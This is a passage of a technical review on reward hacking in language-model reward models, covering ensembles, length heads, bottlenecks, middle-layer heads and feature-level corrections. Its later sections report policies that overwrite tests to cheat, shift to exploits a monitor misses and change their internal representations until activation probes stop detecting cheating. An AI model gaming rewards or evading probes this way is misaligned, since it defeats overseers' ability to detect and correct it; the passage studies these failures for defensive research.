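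Even a clear answer would not show how deep in the model the exploit takes effect, because attention can draw on the whole string in the first layer as well as in the last.

### Tests that would locate the effect

The simplest test is to take an attack string and GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and project each layer's state onto the reward direction for both. At the speed that Nadaf reported for an earlier Skywork model with the same architecture, all 800 strings would take little more than an hour. A researcher should also record the state's length before normalisation, to see whether a string adds something along w′ or removes everything else. An unusually early rise along the reward direction would be informative, but a late one would not prove a late cause, for the reasons given earlier.

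Activation patching could go further, and matching tokens is easier with gibberish because the control text doesn't need to make sense. A researcher can replace tokens one for one until the score collapses, then restore the original activations one layer and one position at a time. Nadaf's check for abnormal activations would be of little use here, because its normal range comes from clean preference data and it would probably flag the attack strings before any patching.

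A researcher could test whether the fault is in the readout by freezing every layer, recording the final hidden states of attack strings and ordinary responses, and fitting a new head to rank both correctly. As with HARVE's training pairs, success on the strings used for fitting would be weak evidence, so the test would need strings from a separate search. For those strings, the fault would be in the readout if the new head rejected them and kept its accuracy on ordinary pairs, and in the representation if no head could do both.

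The new head would then need to be tested against a fresh attack. Every head gives its maximum score to some direction w′, and refitting the head only changes that direction. The layers below determine whether any text can produce a state near the new one. Bukharin and colleagues needed two rounds of retraining all the layers before their attack stopped working. Repeating their procedure but retraining only the head would show whether the attack can always find another exploit while the layers below stay frozen.

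## What do defences built into training show about the depth of the fault?

Some defences against exploits are possible only when training a new reward model, not when editing a finished one. Researchers have averaged the scores of several models, added a separate head for length, kept the layers close to those of a language model, passed the final hidden state through a bottleneck, and read the score from a middle layer. Each method changes a different part of the model, so its results are evidence about where the fault lies. Most of them let many layers adjust at once, as retraining on adversarial examples does, so that evidence is indirect.

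### Ensembles and the pretraining seed

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines, usually by averaging. It helps only if the members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested where such differences come from. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On ordinary validation data, the 25 had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points.

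The differences between the reward models became clear when one model picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post and the others scored its choice. The table gives the average scores.

| Who scores the summary | 220M parameters | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, before selection | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| The model that picked it | 1.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 1.91 | 2.74 | 2.63 |
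| Models with different pretraining | 1.71 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

At 3 billion parameters, the reward model that chose a response scored it 0.53 higher than reward models with different pretraining did. Models with the same pretraining shared 0.28 of that excess, and the other 0.25 was specific to one fine-tuning run.

Developers normally add the reward head when fine-tuning begins, as a new layer with random weights. Two reward models with the same pretraining therefore start with identical layers below the head, and those layers are the only thing they share that the other models lack. Errors that only these two share must originate in those layers.

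However, an error doesn't have to be repaired where it originates. One pretraining run might leave length and quality entangled, which would be an error in the representation. Another might leave a strong length signal on a separate axis, which every head fitted on top then uses. The second error also originates below the head, but a different w would correct it. Comparing seeds can't distinguish the two cases.

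The share of the excess that comes from pretraining also shrank as the models grew, from 73 per cent at the smallest size to 53 per cent at the largest. On a dialogue task, where the models picked the best of 32 replies, the share fell from 64 to 41 per cent. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the pretraining seed may have a weaker effect in current reward models, which are often larger than 3 billion parameters.

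Averaging five reward models with different pretraining worked better than averaging five that differed only in fine-tuning. At the largest model size, summaries chosen by best-of-64 selection beat the starting policy's summaries 90.0 per cent of the time with varied pretraining, 87.3 per cent with varied fine-tuning alone and 85.3 per cent with a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model, which might share the ensemble members' errors because it was trained on the same preference data. When a separate language model, PaLM 2, was the judge, varied pretraining still did better on summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on dialogue.

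### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that no ensemble removed. When they trained a dialogue policy against the ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50 per cent. In the preference data, roughly 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers had that format. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Each reward model in the ensemble pushed policies toward the same exploits, so their average did too.

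Suppose member i of an ensemble scores a response as its true quality plus b + e_i, where b is an error all members share and e_i is its own. If the members' own errors are independent, averaging k members divides the variance of those errors by k but leaves b unchanged. For example, if five models weight length at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their average still weights it at 0.3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for the policy, showing that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that is best for the biased average.

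An exploit that survives five separate pretraining runs probably comes from something the runs share, such as the preference data or the architecture. This doesn't show how deep the fault lies, because biased data can teach either five heads to weight length or five sets of layers to mix length with quality. The exploit of writing answers as lists is harder to blame on the data, because preferred answers contained lists no more often than rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members all extrapolate in the same wrong way once the policy moves far from the training examples.

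Other researchers have used more cautious rules than averaging the ensemble's scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes taking the lowest score, so that one low score is enough to block an exploit, and subtracting a multiple of the variance between members. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tested an ensemble whose members differ only in small adapters. A policy trained on the average score still over-optimised, and a penalty on disagreement stopped it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse than other rules and that the plain average was usually the best or close to it. They used human preferences, whereas the 2023 study used synthetic labels. Human labels may carry biases that every member learns, and no rule based on disagreement can detect those.

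### Ensembles that vary only the head

An ensemble tests the readout alone if its members share every layer and differ only in their heads. The ensemble in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), whose disagreement was only weakly related to the model's actual errors, doesn't meet this condition. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, and the researchers then fine-tuned each entire network on its own random half of the data. This early negative result therefore concerns models with a common pretraining, like the weaker of Eisenstein and colleagues' two ensembles, and isn't evidence about heads. People sometimes cite it as a test of the readout, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes the ensemble as linear heads on a shared backbone.

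The 2024 paper built models with several heads and reports that they captured uncertainty better, especially when using the lowest head's score. It attributes the difference from the earlier result to its tasks, which were more open-ended than summarisation. The two designs also vary different things, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference.

Algebra gives a firmer limit on what such an ensemble can detect. Two heads w₁ and w₂ on the same final hidden state disagree about a pair of responses by

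(w₁ − w₂)·Δh

If a flaw leaves no trace in the final hidden state, Δh is zero and all the heads agree. In the earlier toy example, a flattering answer and an honest one produce the same vector, so each head gives both the same score. Heads can disagree only when the state has moved in a direction that the training data did not constrain.

The same limit applies to methods that need less compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) examines whether a developer could measure uncertainty in any trained reward model without an ensemble. For a linear head, a standard statistical formula gives the standard deviation of the score gap as √(Δhᵀ Σ Δh), where the matrix Σ describes how uncertain the weights remain after training. The standard deviation is also zero when Δh is zero.

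Disagreement between heads could still help locate the fault. If heads that fit the preference data equally well score an exploit differently, that suggests the fault is in the readout. If the heads agree but models with different pretraining do not, the fault is more likely to be in the layers. Agreement across all heads and models would not help locate it, because heads fitted to the same biased data will all have learned to reward length.

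### One head for length and one for quality

*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two linear heads on the same final hidden state, one meant to collect the reward for length and the other the reward for everything else. The developer discards the length head before using the model. Training combines three terms:

- the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores
- a length term, which pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1
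- an orthogonality term, which pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle

The researchers trained it from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 comparisons. In the test data, the preferred answer was longer 66 per cent of the time. The rank correlation in the table (Kendall's τ) is 1 when scores rise strictly with length and 0 when the two orderings are unrelated.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs (%) | Better answer longer (%) | Better answer shorter (%) |
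|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| Two heads, length term only | −0.04 | 70.1 | 83.3 | 44.8 |
| Two heads, both terms | 0.01 | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 |

The correlation disappeared, but most of the gap between the last two columns remained. It shrank from 47.5 to 37.0 points, and ODIN still did worse than guessing when the better answer was shorter. Part of the gap may be legitimate, if the longer answers that people preferred were better by a wide margin. But a correlation over many prompts can also hide a preference for length within each prompt. For example, answers of 100 and 200 tokens to one question might score 1 and 2, while answers of 300 and 400 tokens to another score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length is zero, yet the longer answer wins both times. ODIN's length term can miss such a preference because its formula handles preferred and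 rejected answers separately and never directly compares the two answers in a pair.

The paper argues that two heads should give the model more capacity than one. But the sum of two linear heads is itself a linear head:

w_Q·h + w_L·h = (w_Q + w_L)·h

Once the developer drops w_L, ODIN is an ordinary reward model with the reward direction w_Q. The orthogonality term doesn't guarantee that w_Q ignores length. As with the edits to finished heads, whether it does depends on the angle between w_Q and the direction in which the whole hidden state moves as length rises, which may differ from w_L. The results are consistent with this, since the length term alone removed nearly all the correlation between reward and length.

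The ODIN researchers trained all the model's parameters, so its layers may have learned to represent length differently. ODIN would be good evidence for an error in the readout if they had trained only the heads. Freezing the ordinary model's layers and fitting the two heads on top would show how much of the improvement depended on changes to the layers.

### Keeping the layers close to a language model

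Yang and colleagues' Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) protects the layers instead of the head. At the start of training, the new head's weights are random. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the preferred answer's final hidden state in the direction

(1 − σ(Δr))·w

so the first updates move the layers along a random direction, which can damage features that pretraining built. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore kept the part of the language model that predicts the next word and trained it alongside the reward head on the same hidden states. The total loss is (1 − α) times the reward loss plus α times a text-generation loss. The version they adopted as the default simply raises the probability of the preferred answers.

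One of their baselines is better evidence about depth than GRM itself. For this baseline, they froze all the layers of the language model, Gemma-2B-it, and trained only a nonlinear head. The table shows percentage accuracy with 40,000 and with 400,000 training comparisons.

| Test set | Frozen layers | Ordinary training | Ensemble of three | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (source of the training data) | 63.9 → 63.8 | 68.8 → 72.1 | 69.9 → 72.8 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
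| HHH-Alignment | 68.6 → 66.4 | 70.3 → 73.4 | 72.2 → 76.8 | 78.7 → 79.8 |
| MT-Bench | 68.2 → 69.5 | 69.1 → 71.2 | 71.1 → 73.7 | 73.0 → 73.4 |

Ten times as much data did not improve the frozen model on its own test set, while the ordinarily trained model gained 3.3 points. The head was nonlinear, so the shortfall did not come from poorly chosen weights for a linear map. The final hidden state evidently lacked some of the information needed to judge quality, or held it in a form that such a head couldn't extract. Training the layers made that information available to the head. This result comes from one small model, and its last layer had learned to predict words, so an earlier layer might have worked better.

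GRM's gains were largest on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 training comparisons, it beat ordinary training by 1.1 points on the familiar Unified-Feedback data and by 6.4 on the unfamiliar HHH-Alignment data. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 87.0 on RewardBench, against 84.7 for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which has the same base model and training data. Most of that difference came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4 to 92.3 per cent. Ordinary training had therefore lost, or failed to develop, something useful in the layers.

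Later tests of models from the GRM family show that better layers don't guarantee a sound readout. In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues edited only the head of GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the model that usually scored answers higher without their hedges. This corrected most of its errors on the targeted patterns, so its layers already separated most of those answers. No matched model trained without the text-generation loss was tested the same way, so GRM's training may or may not have helped the layers do this.

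### Squeezing the final state through a bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, restrict how much information can pass from the layers to the score. An extra layer on top of the language model turns each response into a mean μ and a spread σ for every entry of a new vector, the latent state. The model draws the latent state at random from that distribution during training, and a small network turns it into the score. The loss adds a charge for information. For one entry, the charge is

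½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

multiplied by a constant β. An entry with mean 0 and spread 1 costs nothing, because it is pure noise whatever the response says. An entry with mean 2 and spread 0.5 costs about 2.3. Training should therefore keep only information that lowers the preference loss by more than it costs.

A bottleneck is meant to filter out features irrelevant to human preference. But in most preference data, length helps predict which answer the annotator chose, so it counts as relevant. Length is also a single number, so encoding it takes little of the bottleneck's capacity. Training therefore puts pressure on the bottleneck to discard accidental details, but little pressure to discard a surface cue that predicts the label.

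The team's later benchmark results fit this. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared InfoRM with ordinary reward models built on four language models. InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate on RewardBench, but only 0.4 to 1.2 points more accurate on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models favour substance over style. They don't report RM-Bench's Hard split separately, so a larger gain there could have offset a loss on the Easy split.

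The 2025 paper also qualifies the first paper's results. In the original simulations, where a larger reward model stood in for people, InfoRM consistently prevented over-optimisation. In the later experiments, which used real preference data, exploits still appeared on prompts about harmful requests. GPT-4 compared answers from two Qwen2.5-7B policies, one trained with InfoRM and the other with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, it preferred the InfoRM policy's answer 29.7 per cent of the time and the other policy's answer 37.8 per cent of the time. On helpfulness prompts, it preferred InfoRM by 62.1 to 14.7 per cent.

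### Exploits as outliers

Miao and colleagues' findings about InfoRM's latent space are more relevant to the question of depth. They had GPT-4 label responses as exploits if they were overcautious, off-target, or verbose and repetitive. In the latent space, these responses lay far from those the policy gave before reinforcement learning, while the trained policy's other responses stayed close. The pattern held for four language models across 15 datasets.

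They measured distance in a way that allows for how much ordinary responses vary:

D = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m))

Here s is a response's latent state, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the ordinary responses. If those responses have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a shift of 1 counts as 0.1 standard deviations on the first axis and 10 on the second. Plain distance and cosine did not separate the exploits clearly, so the exploits probably differ from ordinary responses along directions in which ordinary responses hardly vary.

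The extra layer computes the latent state from the language model's last layer, so any difference visible in the latent state must be present in that layer's output. These exploits are therefore not blind spots in InfoRM, but a linear head might still be unable to reject them. Suppose that good answers cluster around (2, 0) and exploits lie at (2, 5) and (2, −5). Any nonzero weight on the second entry lowers the score of one exploit and raises the score of the other, while a penalty on squared distance from (2, 0) lowers both. Miao and colleagues use a penalty of this form, subtracting a multiple of D from the reward during reinforcement learning. The example falls between the two kinds of error, since the hidden state separates the exploits from good answers but no choice of w can reject both exploits.

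The researchers found that outliers in an ordinary reward model were more scattered and did not reliably indicate exploits, so the bottleneck must have changed what the layers or the extra layer compute. To compute their detection statistic, they applied a further mapping that makes exploits stand out more and discarded unusual examples from the reference group, so the raw separation may be weaker than the statistic suggests. It is unclear whether the result extends to gibberish. Running the attack strings from the previous section through InfoRM would show whether text that scores close to the ceiling also lands far from ordinary responses.

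### Reading the score from a middle layer

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) move the head to a language model's middle layer. They first train a sparse autoencoder on that layer, using only the last token of each sentence. They then remove all the layers above, freeze the autoencoder's encoder, and train the remaining layers and a linear head on preference data. The resulting model, SARM, computes its score as a weighted sum of the few features active at the last token.

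An extended version of the paper (2025) compares five depths in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25 per cent overall.

| Layer that the head reads | Overall | Safety | Factuality | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 36.2 | 43.8 | 37.3 | 46.7 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 82.9 | 49.9 | 49.2 |
| 14 | 62.5 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| 21 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 58.6 | 62.8 |
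| 28 | 62.9 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 61.2 |

With only half the network, SARM came within two points of the best result. In Skywork's reward model, Nadaf saw the preference appear along w only in the last few layers. SARM shows that a network can form a usable preference much earlier if it is trained with the head attached there, so the late appearance in Skywork partly reflects where its developers attached the head. SARM's result does not show that Skywork's middle layers hold the same preference, because SARM's layers adapted to the earlier head during training.

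Accuracy also improves at different depths for different categories. Between layers 10 and 14, it rose by only 2.0 points on safety but by 11.5 on maths. Telling a refusal from a harmful answer apparently takes fewer layers than checking a calculation. If surface cues are as easy to detect as refusals, they would be available to a reward model at layers too early to judge correctness. However, a head at layer 10 also has fewer trainable layers beneath it, which could affect accuracy separately from the head's position. An experiment that kept the same layers and moved only the head would separate the two effects.

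SARM's features make some faults in the readout visible without any attack. GPT-4o described one feature with a large positive weight as being about ethical considerations, but one of its three printed examples is a polite offer to answer further questions. Another positively weighted feature, described as guidance and support, fires on a similar offer. Riggs found a similar reward for pleasantries in an older model. A developer could set such a weight to zero, but the first feature also fires on advice never to request sensitive information by email, so the edit would also remove a deserved reward.

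The researchers used RM-Bench to interpret features, but did not use it to measure how strongly style affects SARM's scores. Running RM-Bench's Hard split on the five versions would be one of the more direct tests of depth. If the preference for style were already strong at layer 10 and weakened with each added layer, the later layers would be correcting an early fault, whereas a preference that grew with depth would suggest that they were introducing the fault.

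*SparseRM*, whose middle-layer result came up earlier, builds its head differently. It ranks a chosen layer's features by how differently they fire on preferred and rejected answers, keeps the top K for each group, and measures how far the hidden state extends along the directions of these 2K features. A small network turns the measurements into a score. The ranking favours features that predict preference, whatever the reason, so if annotators tended to choose longer answers, a feature that tracks length would rank highly. Moving the head to the middle of the network therefore does not protect against surface cues in the data.

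## Do corrected reward models hold up when a policy optimises against them?

Corrected reward models have held up fairly well in the few mild tests researchers have run. When reward models chose among 64 responses, projecting out a length direction weakened the link between score and length, and most models chose slightly better responses. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy can move towards whatever errors remain. The closest published experiment to that test used a reconstruction of the reward model instead of the original.

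### Why fixed pairs are weak evidence

During training, a policy keeps writing new responses and shifts towards those that the corrected reward model overrates. A benchmark doesn't capture this shift because it contains the same pairs before and after the correction. A reward model could rank 95 per cent of benchmark pairs correctly and still score most of the trained policy's responses incorrectly.

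Lamparth and colleagues prove their result about fixed data with an example in which the benchmark and the correction stay the same and only the starting policy changes. Suppose the score is length + confidence + quality, and the correction deletes length. If the policy's responses are normally distributed and λ is the price of moving away from the starting policy, then at the optimum the correction changes the policy's average quality and confidence by

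change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / λ

change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / λ

Both covariances describe the starting policy's responses. The table sets λ to 1.

| Longer responses from the starting policy are | Cov(length, quality) | Cov(length, confidence) | Change in quality | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Better | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
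| Slightly better and less confident | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

The same correction helps one policy, harms another and makes a third more confident but slightly worse. Benchmark accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because the benchmark's responses come from elsewhere. (Lamparth and colleagues count any shift in another cue as substitution. In the example in their proof, the other cue falls.)

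The exception is a benchmark whose responses come from the starting policy. A researcher can weight each response by e^(r/λ) to estimate the result of training. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes, and many exploits are likely to be among those responses.

Accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but it affects a policy the same way as doubling the KL penalty weight λ. In Fein and colleagues' tests, projecting out length narrowed the average gap between the better and worse responses on RewardBench 2 from 2.81 to 2.49 points for AllenAI's model. A policy trained on the corrected scores might exploit them less only because it stays closer to the initial policy, so a fair test would compare policies at equal KL divergence from the initial policy.

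Benchmark scores still partly predict how optimisation turns out. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Fein and colleagues tested their length projection with best-of-N selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 responses to each prompt, and the researchers selected the response that each of five reward models scored highest, before and after the projection. The prompts were open-ended requests from AlpacaEval and arithmetic questions from GSM8K. The researchers measured the directions on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

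| Reward model | Correlation between score and length (AlpacaEval) | Win rate against the uncorrected model's choices (%) | Arithmetic accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8 | 65.8 → 65.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
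| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5 | 68.3 → 68.5 |

The correlations are calculated across responses to the same prompt, and their average size fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The win rates are adjusted for length. Mean arithmetic accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models averaged 69.4 per cent both before and after.

Those four had little length bias to remove on these questions, since their correlations on GSM8K were already between −0.03 and 0.03. They had penalised the artificially lengthened solutions in the earlier test, but the responses here probably varied much less in length, so a length bias would have little effect.

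AllenAI's model is the exception on AlpacaEval. The projection removed most of its penalty on length, yet the responses it selected were worse by this measure. This may be because the direction captured some quality as well as length. Fein and colleagues found it by comparing the two longest responses to each prompt with the two shortest, without keeping quality equal. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the length-adjusted win rate itself responds to changes in length, which could also explain part of the loss.

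The same test revealed a failure that did not show up on fixed data. Huang and colleagues (2025) had proposed fitting a curve of score against length over all prompts and subtracting it. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average correlation between score and length over all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The arithmetic accuracy of AllenAI's model fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

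Best-of-64 selection is a weak test because it can only choose text that the policy already writes. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further.

### Training a policy on an edited model's labels

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda and colleagues edited reward models with CIRM, which fixes cue-related neurons at their median values. They then trained policies on preferences labelled by the edited models, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without scoring any new text. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' answers with its own answers to the same AlpacaEval prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

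| Source of the labels | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 37.5 | 47.5 | 2,193 |
| GRM with CIRM | 41.9 | 50.1 | 2,201 |
| GRM with a length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 1,571 |
| FsfairX | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2,368 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 39.5 | 51.2 | 2,345 |
| FsfairX with a length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1,881 |

CIRM improved both win rates, but the policies' answers stayed almost exactly the same length, so the improvement can't have come from shorter answers. It may come from the other four cues. For FsfairX it may also be noise, because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts and the gain is under two points. The plain length penalty did shorten the answers, and it beat CIRM on the length-controlled win rate but lost to it on the raw one. Both results held when the researchers trained Gemma-2-9B-it instead. Which method looks better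 depends on how much of a judge's preference for longer answers is justified.

DPO does not test whether an edit withstands optimisation. The reward model labels five existing responses per prompt and is not used again, so it never scores any new exploit the policy finds. HARVE has even less evidence of this kind, because all its published results come from fixed pairs.

### Reinforcement learning against a reconstructed reward model

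In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning against a reward model after removing some of its internal features. They started from a policy that had already learned exploits, and assumed that the developer no longer had access to the reward model used to train it. So they trained a new reward model, with about 100 million parameters, to score one response from the exploiting policy above four from the same policy before reinforcement learning. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with those of the original reward models.

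A sparse autoencoder then rewrites the new model's final hidden state as a few active features, which splits the score into

r ≈ Σ_i (w·d_i) f_i + constant

Here f_i is how strongly feature i fires, and d_i is the direction it adds to the hidden state. The researchers collected 100 to 500 known exploits and flagged any feature that raised their scores by more than two standard deviations above its normal contribution. They flagged 22 features for length, including ones for restatement and needless caveats, and 19 for excessive caution.

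Finally, the researchers trained the exploiting policy further with PPO, either dropping the flagged features from the score or subtracting them as a penalty. The true reward in the table comes from a simulated setting where they knew the right score.

| Training | True reward | Longer but worse responses (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original reward | 3.52 | 42 | 23.4 |
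| PPO with a length penalty | 3.85 | 32 | 16.8 |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | – | 14.5 |
| Flagged features dropped | 4.21 | 21 | 10.8 |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 16 | 8.2 |

Both corrections reduced every exploit that Beigi and colleagues measured, and the policies still refused about 91 per cent of harmful requests. This is the best available evidence that a correction at the final hidden state can keep working during reinforcement learning. The reconstruction alone probably didn't cause the improvement, because a fresh policy trained on the full reconstructed score won only 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons with the exploiting policy, as judged by GPT-4. However, the researchers don't report how often the fresh policy used the exploits.

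The test was still limited. The KL penalty held each policy close to the exploiting policy it started from, and the paper gives no results for longer training. The test also measured only the exploits that the researchers had set out to remove. The flagged features were imperfect detectors, ranking a random exploit above a random ordinary response between 86 and 91 per cent of the time. A policy trained for longer might find exploits that they miss.

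### Ways round a removed direction

Removing a length direction from an ordinary reward model's final hidden state may not stop a policy trained against it from exploiting length, because other directions may also encode length. For example, padding might shift the hidden state along one axis in prose and another in code, with a weight of 0.3 on each. Removing a direction measured on prose would eliminate only one of these weights, so padding code would still raise the score. In the best-of-64 test, Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B kept about two thirds of its correlation between score and length, even though the direction came from the same kind of prompt. Some of the remaining correlation may be justified if longer responses were better.

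Earlier layers can also make the effect of a cue depend on the prompt. Suppose that after a correction, padding adds 1 point on half of all prompts and subtracts 1 point on the rest. Its average effect is zero, so the correction looks complete. But a policy that learns to pad only where it raises the score gains half a point per prompt on average. A policy could exploit Skywork this way, because triple spaces raised its scores for conspiracy theories and lowered them for work emails. Removing the average shift would leave both effects largely in place.

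HARVE gives a policy another way to exploit the reward model, because its edited head penalises the hacking directions instead of ignoring them. A linear penalty on moving along a direction also rewards moving the opposite way. If the direction points towards missing caveats, a policy could gain reward by adding caveats everywhere. For RM-Mistral, each step in the opposite direction would increase the reward one and a half times as much as a step towards the original exploit did before the edit. The penalty in *IR³* doesn't have this problem, because a feature's activation can't fall below zero. Once it reaches zero, the policy can't gain any more reward by suppressing the feature.

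### Moving to a different exploit

A policy can also exploit a cue other than the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this in a reinforcement learning experiment with a length penalty, which changes the score but not the reward model's internals. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for 600 steps, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each setting. They then asked the policies trivia questions and had them state their confidence.

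| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Trivia accuracy (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 0.81 | 56 | 60 |
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 56 | 61 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 52 | 61 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 41 | 62 |

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty led the policy to gain reward through confident answers instead of long ones. The highest penalty clearly did harm, but this explanation is less certain. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, so the policy became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. They did not test whether the reward model increasingly scored confident answers higher during training. Training without a penalty had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and the highest penalty made them shorter than before training. The penalty may have been too strong for a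 reward model with little length bias to correct.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that a policy switches exploits when one is blocked. In its experiments, a monitor could detect some forms of cheating but not others. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, or filtered it out of training, the policy kept cheating, but almost only in ways the monitor missed. Their alternative lets the policy learn to cheat but confines what it learns to a small set of added weights, which they then delete. This cut cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. The monitor evaluated the policy's behaviour and was not an edit to a reward model, but the incentive is the same because blocking one exploit leaves the others rewarded.

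### Probes that a policy learned to evade

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, directly studied evasion of activation probes, using probes on the policy's own activations rather than a reward model's. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe detected cheating. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat.

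The policy first found ways of cheating that the probe would have missed even before training. Later, once cheating was already common, the policy's internal representations shifted so that the probe no longer detected it. That shift can't happen in a frozen reward model, because training never changes its weights. But the policy can still search for text that the corrected model scores wrongly, and in these experiments that was enough for cheating to become common.

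Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. A simulated monitor with 90 per cent accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher accuracy before training. Cheating against the simulated monitor earned an expected reward of about 0.8, compared with 1.25 for an honest attempt, and the policy could not raise the reward for cheating by learning a pattern in the errors. A real probe makes systematic mistakes, which a policy can find and repeat. An edited reward model with a low error rate on fixed pairs can therefore still be unsafe if its remaining errors follow a pattern.

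Probes worked better when the researchers trained them on cheating from earlier runs of the same task. These probes prevented cheating from taking hold in repeats of those runs. They also suppressed it in runs with new random seeds, although the policy's representations again began to shift. The equivalent for a reward model would be to train a policy against the corrected model, collect the exploits it finds, and measure new directions from them.

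A researcher could also use that procedure to compare corrections at different depths, by editing one copy of a reward model in its early layers and another at its head, then training a policy against each to the same KL divergence. If refitting the head on the exploits from one run also stopped the exploits in the next, changing the head would be enough. If each new policy found exploits that no refitted head could reject without losing accuracy on ordinary responses, the layers below would have to change.
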